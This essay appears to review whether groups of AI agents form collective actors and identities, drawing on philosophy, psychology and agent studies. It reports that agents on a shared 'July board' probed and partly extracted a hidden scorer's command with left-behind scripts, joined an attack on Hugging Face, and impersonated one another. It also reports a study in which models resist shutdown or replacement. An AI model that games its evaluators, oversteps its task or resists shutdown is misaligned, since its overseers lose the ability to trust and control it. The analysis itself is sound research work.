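*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law should pick out lasting units with stable, coherent goals, because a penalty deters only if it falls on the agent whose goals led to the harm. In the paper's example, a Claude assistant tries to speed up a home internet connection by making seventeen copies of itself and consulting several other AI systems. Months later, the FBI arrives because one of the AIs had used a defence contractor's network. Knowing which copies share weights doesn't settle whether the Claudes are one agent or eighteen. Under the paper's standard, agents running different models could belong to one unit, but copies with rival goals would not.

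### Is there anything beyond similar outputs?

A sceptic can accept that there are many agents and still deny that they form a collective. On this view, similar models given similar prompts have produced similar text, and an observer has called the pattern a collective. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025) gives this view some support by arguing that many systems described as multi-agent lack autonomy and social interaction. Some philosophers have doubts about human groups too. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with research on how individuals synchronise their intentions.

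The sceptic is right about the matching names, and about the two agents on OpenAI's board that separately invented mailboxes. But similar outputs can't explain why one agent waits while another runs a test, or why one takes over a job that another has left. A more careful sceptic would accept that the agents influenced each other but argue that their individual reasons explain everything, as with List's strikers. The best evidence against this would be a group view that no member had worked out alone, or an aim that the group kept working towards while its members changed.

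### Moltbook, the Fermat team and the July board

The table applies the four accounts to the three cases. Its example of a directed team is the first group of Claude agents that formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

| Account | Moltbook | Fermat team | July board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert: joint commitment | no good evidence | little sign among the agents | in some pairs and small teams |
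| Bratman: interlocking intentions | at most in some threads | partly, with the platform's help | yes, in several projects |
| French: organised body | only the business that runs the site | yes | rudimentary |
| List and Pettit: views, aims and action | no | yes, with an aim set by a person | yes for some projects, doubtful for the whole |

Gilbert and Bratman wrote about people. The table is based on the assumption that an agent has an intention if a plan in its context steadily guides what it does. Someone who thinks intentions require consciousness would leave the first two rows empty.

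Moltbook had no view or aim of its own. Upvotes loosely combined members' opinions, but no joint action depended on them, and they had no detectable effect on what agents wrote next. Very few pairs of agents ever replied to each other, which left little room for interlocking plans. The complaints about token spam come closest to Gilbert's account, because the agents that complained acted as though they were entitled to object, but the spammers had never shown any readiness to be bound. The Church of Molt had prophets and tenets, as an organisation might, but the studies record no decision that it made and carried out. The business behind the site does have a decision structure, but the agents are not part of it.

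**The Fermat team.** A person wrote this team's goal and occasionally set its priorities. Its platform worked rather like the committee that votes on conditions and draws the conclusion from them, except that a computer checked each step. The platform marked a theorem as proved once agents had proved everything it depended on, so no agent had to work through the whole proof. The team therefore had more settled results than any one member had worked out, and it used them to choose its next tasks. This meets List and Pettit's conditions, which don't require a group to choose its own goal. The robot that dealt with bottles didn't choose its goal either.

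It is less clear who belonged to this actor. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people setting the strategy and Claude doing the work, which suggests that the group included the researcher. But a later team of 1,000 agents completed the proof with no human direction during the run, so the group does not need a human member while it works.

French would recognise the platform's procedures as a decision structure, and a new agent could continue where another had stopped. Gilbert's account fits worst, because agents didn't need to know whose tasks they were doing and nothing suggests that they had committed themselves to one another. Bratman's account fits the reviewers who corrected each other's statements, but elsewhere the platform handled much of the coordination between agents' plans.

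On the July board, the best candidate for a collective actor is a project to find out how the scorer worked. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, but agent 49903 realised that a script left behind could still post a message to the board when the scorer read the flag. An agent that left such a script gained nothing for itself and risked disrupting its own scoring.

Wijk and colleagues report that several agents near the end of their budgets then tried the idea, but the first real signals revealed little except that something had read the flag. The effort lapsed until PHASEONE[big] assigned it to a series of new owners, who recruited other agents to run tests. On 11 July an agent called URI23816B, with help from about half a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that ran the real scorer. Later agents used this fragment to target their scripts more precisely.

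The project's aim outlasted the runs of several agents that worked on it, and a result from one agent changed what others did. An observer who knew the aim could have predicted that some agent would try again after a failure, without knowing which one. These are reasonable grounds for saying that for a few days the project had views and aims and acted on them. The case isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, and a population of helpful agents that all feared the same scorer might have behaved much the same way.

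The whole board of 1,200 agents fits List and Pettit's account less well. Its most important belief, that the scorer was strict, was largely the sum of individual agents' conclusions from the same research paper. The board had no procedure for settling what it thought or would do as a whole. Most agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face gave reasons connected with their own tasks, so they look more like strikers than employees of a firm. OpenAI's description of a collective with objectives fits the organised projects better than the whole board.

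Bratman's conditions hold in some small teams. When agent D announced a countdown before restoring B's file, and B later agreed to leave the file to D, each fitted its plans to the other's. Gilbert's account applies to KAM1196A's promise, which another agent pressed it to keep. It doesn't apply to the agent that allowed 40 seconds for a veto, because agents that hadn't seen the message could not have shown they were ready to commit to anything. The signatures introduced on 13 July resemble French's rules for recognising an official decision, but no author held an office that carried the right to decide for the board.

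The single-agent view fits this case poorly, even though nearly all the agents ran the same model. EARLY[big] hesitated because ending its run would help the team but forfeit its own chance of passing. That conflict makes sense only if its aims were partly separate from the others'. GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which had different weights, also took part.

An experiment could help show whether agents share a collective aim or just have similar individual ones. Researchers could rebuild the board and give a few agents good evidence that the scorer checks only the flag. If each agent is pursuing only its own task, those agents should submit their flags and leave, but if a project has an aim of its own, its owners should pass on the correction and cancel experiments that no longer serve a purpose.

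### What follows for responsibility

A group can be an agent without being a fit target for blame. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) limits group responsibility to organised collectives that are moral agents. Under the conditions in List's 2021 paper, the group must be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgement, have access to the relevant information, and control the choice. A company can meet the first condition through an ethics committee or a compliance department. On the July board, one agent's veto stopped a misleading email, but the agents used no procedure to judge whether the attack itself was right or wrong. Even if the scorer project was a group agent, it probably did not meet List's conditions for responsibility.

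List holds the people behind a system responsible for their part in designing, authorising or operating it, which here would mean OpenAI. He accepts that they may bear less responsibility in total than a person would for the same harm. He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on the full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

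## What bodies, shared places and continuing members do for group identity

Group identity here means that members treat themselves as belonging to a group and act on that membership. They may do so even in a group too loose to count as a collective actor. Members of a human group can usually see one another, can get hurt, and remember the next day who they were with. AI agents have none of this unless someone builds it for them. If group identity depends on such things, the agents on the July board could at best imitate it.

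### Moving in time

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim made the classic argument that group feeling begins when people physically gather. In *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), he drew on reports of Aboriginal Australian clans that lived scattered for much of the year and then met for ceremonies. Hours of singing and dancing produced an excitement he called collective effervescence, and people came away feeling part of something larger than themselves. Durkheim saw this as a society renewing itself, though Le Bon would have seen a loss of judgement. Durkheim also thought that the feeling fades after people go home, and that the clan's emblem sustains it until the next gathering.

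In *Synchrony and Cooperation* (2009), Wiltermuth and Heath tested part of this idea on groups of three. Some groups walked around a campus in step and others walked normally. Each person then picked a number from 1 to 7 without talking. Everyone earned most if all three picked 7, but anyone who picked a high number earned little if somebody else picked a low one. People who had walked in step picked 5.4 on average in the first round, compared with 3.6 for the others, but the difference was not significant in later rounds.

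In another of their experiments, cooperating cost members money. A token was worth 50 cents to a member who kept it, but putting it into a common pot gave each of the three members 25 cents. Groups that had first sung "O Canada" in time kept contributing over five rounds, while contributions fell in groups whose members had heard the song at different speeds. Singing in time worked as well as singing and moving in time. It didn't make members happier, which doesn't fit Durkheim's idea of effervescence, but those who had sung in time felt more strongly that they were on the same team.

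The effect may be much smaller than these figures suggest, or not real. Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022) report in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research* that in about three quarters of published synchrony studies, the experimenter apparently knew which people had moved together and could have treated them more warmly. Cooperation did not increase in two attempts to repeat the "O Canada" task with experimenters who lacked this knowledge. Atwood and colleagues also described the walking experiment to 216 people and asked how the walkers would feel. They predicted that walking in step would increase trust, connection and team feeling but make no difference to happiness, the same pattern Wiltermuth and Heath had found.

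Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues (2023), in *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect*, reply that studies without this weakness have also had positive results. Romero-Naranjo (2026), in *Beyond unison*, mentions experiments with infants and in virtual reality among these studies. In the nine experiments where the experimenter did not know who had moved together, synchrony still affected people's attitudes but had no detectable effect on their behaviour. Nine experiments can't rule out a modest effect on behaviour, but they make synchrony weak evidence that groups need bodies.

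Moving together may also be partly a result of cooperation. In *Work together, move together* (Scheer, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), 34 pairs did a jigsaw puzzle, either jointly or separately, and then jumped on trampolines facing each other. The pairs that had worked jointly jumped more in time with each other. Intention also seems to matter. *Let's Dance Together* (2013) added a condition in which participants worked together to keep time, on the hypothesis that a shared goal would produce the most cooperation. Romero-Naranjo cites a meta-analysis in which synchrony had a larger effect on behaviour when it was intentional.

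Romero-Naranjo's explanation is that making music together shows each player whom to rely on. When players have different parts, a missed beat leaves a gap that everyone can hear and trace to one person. If this explanation is right, players should later favour the partners who played their parts reliably. If synchrony instead makes players distinguish less between themselves and others, they should favour all members equally. Nobody has yet run an experiment to decide between these explanations. If Romero-Naranjo is right, the body's contribution is evidence about who did what, which a log with reliable names could also supply.

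### Shared danger, and groups that rarely meet

In research published in 2009, the British psychologist John Drury and colleagues collected accounts from survivors of disasters, including the bombing of London Underground trains on 7 July 2005. Many of the passengers, who had been strangers, felt that they were all in it together in the dark, smoke-filled carriages. They shared water, tended wounds and waited their turn to leave, whereas older theories predict that crowds panic in emergencies. Across the disasters, survivors who reported a stronger sense of unity also described more helping.

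Drury explains this with the social identity account. The danger gave everyone on the train the same fate, so they came to see themselves as one group. The evidence consists of memories, and people who received help may remember more unity than they felt at the time. Researchers also can't test the explanation by assigning people to a real bombing. But the explanation depends on people seeing that they share a fate, which can happen without bodily danger. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, the chance to win theatre tickets as a group made students conform far more.

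Human groups can also last for decades with little physical contact. Wikipedia's editors have worked together since 2001, mostly under pseudonyms and mostly without meeting. They enforce their rules by undoing edits and blocking accounts, and many call themselves Wikipedians. Newcomers learn the rules from policy pages and archived arguments, often written by people who have since left. Wikipedia's example fits the SIDE model, which says that members who can't be seen may follow a group's norms more closely.

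Debian, a volunteer project that has produced a free operating system since 1993, shows how meeting in person can help a group confirm who its members are. Its developers work online and sign their contributions with cryptographic keys. The project has traditionally asked newcomers to get an existing developer to vouch for their key, usually after the two have met and checked identity documents. Meeting helps link a key to a single person, because a body is hard to fake and nobody has two.

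These groups show that members don't need to gather in one place, but they don't show that members could do without bodies. Editors who never meet still get tired, have reputations to lose, and remember past quarrels.

### Replacing the members one by one

In 1961 the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell measured how well a norm survives when a group's members change. They used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. MacNeil and Sherif describe the design in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976). People left to themselves judged the movement to be about 4 inches. In one version, three of the experimenters' helpers sat with one real participant and said 15 or 16 inches. After each set of judgements, a newcomer replaced one member, so by the fourth generation no helper remained.

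The exaggerated norm outlived the helpers by several generations, but it sank towards 4 inches in every version of the experiment. Each newcomer followed the older members while guessing slightly lower than they did, and then became an older member for the next newcomer. Small losses of this kind add up quickly. Suppose each generation keeps 70% of the norm's effect, which starts at 11.5 inches above the natural estimate. After *g* generations the group's estimate is

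$$4 + 11.5 \times 0.7^{g}$$

After five generations, about 17% of the effect is left, and the group's answer is 5.9 inches. If each generation kept 90% of the effect, the answer would still be 10.8 inches.

MacNeil and Sherif thought the 1961 norm disappeared because it was too far-fetched and too narrow. Natural estimates spread over about 7 inches, but the helpers had kept theirs within 2. In MacNeil and Sherif's own experiment, helpers spread their estimates over 7 inches, centred on either 12 or 18. These norms lasted longer than the 1961 norm, and people conformed less to the more extreme of the two. However, MacNeil and Sherif also doubled the distance to the light, which makes its apparent movement less constrained, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from 1961.

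Groups that started without helpers averaged between about 4 and 6 inches for eight generations. This stability doesn't show that a tradition was passed on, because newcomers would have given much the same answers if nobody had gone before them. The same problem arises in groups of AI agents when a habit comes from their weights, since new agents would have the habit without learning it from the group.

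Teaching newcomers a group's rule doesn't always preserve it. In a 1971 experiment that MacNeil and Sherif describe, Weick and Gilfillan had groups of three choose numbers that added up to a target, without talking. The experimenters taught each newcomer the group's procedure, much as an operator might with a prompt. Groups had replaced complicated procedures with easier ones by the fourth generation, but they kept easy procedures for all eleven generations, even though other procedures were just as easy.

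English spelling is complicated and arbitrary, but it has lasted for centuries. MacNeil and Sherif remark that people use a dictionary mainly to check spelling. A dictionary prevents the kind of decay that Jacobs and Campbell found, because each generation can check its spelling against the record instead of copying its elders' small mistakes.

### What can carry an agent group's identity

Four things can last beyond a single run of a group of agents, and different events destroy them: the model's weights, a persona the operator assigns, a private memory each agent writes for itself, and a shared record.

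| Event | What the group loses | What remains | Example from the July board |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run ends | that agent's context | weights, persona, saved memory, shared record | new owners took over the scorer project |
| An agent's memory resets | what it had learned and promised since it last saved | weights, persona, shared record | an agent found messages it had no memory of writing |
| The operator replaces the model | habits and values from training | persona, memory and record, as the new model reads them | a different model used tools that earlier agents had left |
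| The operator deletes the record | rules and plans stored nowhere else | weights, persona, the memories of agents still running | new boards appeared two days after OpenAI erased the old one |

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, compared the influence of persona and private memory. They put 50 agents on three simulated social platforms with no task, and ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point. Each agent had a fixed persona and kept private notes. In every run, the agents first contacted many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs.

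Some of the same pairs of agents formed repeatedly across the ten runs. Pairs that appeared in at least five runs were 2.7 times as common as chance would predict, even allowing for some agents being more sociable than others. Someone who watched only one run might have attributed such a friendship to what happened in that run, although much of it was already likely from the start. Alisch and colleagues found this only in their main set-up, with one model and one set of personas.

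They then took an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and gave either its persona or its accumulated memory to each of 20 ordinary agents. Either one moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent on a set of personality tests, with memory having slightly more effect. The two effects add up to more than 100%, presumably because the authoritarian agent wrote its memories in its own way, so they also carried some of its persona. In a running world, an agent restarted with another's memory and conversation behaved like that other agent from its next turn.

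All 20 transplants came from one extreme donor, so the 60% may not hold generally. Even so, an operator who keeps an agent's name and persona but wipes its memory has probably replaced much of the member the others knew.

A familiar style is an unreliable guide to whether a member, or a whole group, is the same one as before. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) discusses users who recognise Claude's way of answering in an unfamiliar text. Loi compares this to recognising David Gilmour's sound in a guitar solo, which an expert imitator could also produce. Different systems can have the same character, and a system's character can change while the system persists. A new set of agents that writes in the old board's clipped style may have learned it from the old posts, or may run on the same weights.

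### Norms and knowledge across generations of agents

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what a group loses when departing members leave only a note. The test used 56 small games with hidden rules, such as a machine whose lamps show how to set its dials. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters.

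The notes had room for the rules, because the games' designers had stated them within the same limit. But with all six models, the eighth agent in the chain did only about as well as the single agent had after four rounds. Depending on the model, 19% to 48% of what an agent gains from its history was lost in passing on the notes.

When each newcomer received the complete record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing the agent did no harm in itself. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one, much as each newcomer in Jacobs and Campbell's groups learned from the one before. When the writer could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest.

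Liu's games have true rules that a later agent can rediscover. An arbitrary norm can't be rediscovered this way, so it would probably fade faster in a chain of summaries. The July board kept its original messages as well as agents' summaries of them, which gave newcomers a better chance of learning its rules accurately, but also more chances to read the mistake about the scorer.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, came closer to testing a norm. Their agents played a game in which each could give resources to others. After each generation, the more successful half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, decreased among GPT-4o agents, and did not reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 agents.

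These results may reflect differences in how well models keep a cooperative tradition, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out a bias in how new agents changed the strategies they read. Each model may have been moving towards the strategy it would have favoured anyway, as people watching the light moved towards 4 inches. A comparison group whose survivors are chosen at random would help to separate the two explanations.

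In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents live on a grid, need food, and die when they run out of energy or reach a fixed age. They can leave written notes in the squares, which later agents can read, change or destroy. In one run, an agent left a note ordering everyone to report to one square. Over the next hundred or so time steps, agents left notes calling for independence, followed by one threatening to destroy any unauthorised collaboration.

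These notes alone don't show whether anyone obeyed, but they show that a shared record can preserve disputes as easily as rules. Newcomers who inherit both have to choose a side, so the group may not last even if its record does.

### What a model takes "I" to mean

An agent can hardly identify with a group of its copies without some view of how it is related to them. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on statements defining "I" as the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The statements specified when that self would end but expressed no wish to preserve it. Hao and Ho then gave the models hypothetical choices.

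The first column of figures shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model rejected a proposal to end what it had learned to call itself. The other columns show how often it called an identical copy "me" and how often it agreed to let a copy or an unrelated model replace it.

| "I" means | Change in resistance | Calls a copy "me" | Accepts replacement by a copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
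|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Instance | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |

Without extra training, models almost never regarded their copies as themselves, so sharing weights evidently doesn't create that identification. A fairly small amount of training text changed this, and also changed which losses a model would accept. A model that identified with its weights usually resisted their deletion, but mostly accepted it when an identical copy would continue.

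This could matter a lot for groups like the July board, where recruiters had to talk agents into giving up their runs. An agent that identifies with its instance should be hard to recruit, while one that identifies with a goal might volunteer, because the goal continues without it. But the models in this study only picked options in a described situation and didn't actually give anything up. Hao and Ho also didn't train a model to identify with a team of different agents. The closest identity they used was the model family, which consists of related models that don't work together as a group.

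### Whether a group of agents needs bodies

Nobody seems to have measured norms or loyalties in a group of robots run by language models, though robots seem the natural place to find out what a body adds. *AgentRob* (2026) connects language-model agents on an online forum to physical robots. The agents receive commands through the forum, carry them out and report back. This makes a message board with embodied members technically possible, but the project is about controlling the robots.

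Robot bodies alone would not settle questions of group identity, because a robot's body is less closely tied to its identity than a person's. An operator could load one robot's weights and memory into another robot's body. The other robots would then have to decide whether their old partner was the original body or the one that now held its memory.

The best argument that group identity requires bodies is that members need something to lose. A passenger in a burning carriage can die, whereas an agent that fails a test may lose nothing it cares about, so its talk of common danger would be only words. If group identity requires felt concern, this argument may be right, and no record of agents' messages could refute it. But if group identity means treating oneself as a member and acting on it, then it depends on what members believe is at stake, as when the agents on the July board organised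 against a scorer that did not exist.

Simulated bodies alone have done little to create group identity. Emergence World's agents had locations and could die, yet the GPT-5-mini agents hardly organised before they all died. Moltbook's agents had lasting names but no shared risk or joint work, and they formed few lasting ties. The agents on the July board had no bodies, but they shared a meeting place, believed they faced the same threat, and could mostly tell one another apart. Some kept promises, waited for absent colleagues and gave up their runs for the others. The comparison is only suggestive, because the three groups ran different models for different purposes and OpenAI had trained most of the board's agents to collaborate.

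A group identity of this kind probably does not require bodies, but a body provides things that it does require: a location, something to lose, and a face that nobody else has. Designers have to supply each of these to agents separately, and each can fail separately. On the July board, the threat was imaginary and one agent posted under another's name. Signatures only partly fixed the impersonation, because anyone who copies an agent's key can sign as that agent.

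A better test would keep the model and the task fixed and change one condition at a time. Some groups would have simulated bodies but succeed or fail individually, while others would have no bodies but succeed or fail together. If Drury's explanation carries over to agents, those that succeed or fail together should be quicker to help one another and to object when a member breaks a rule.
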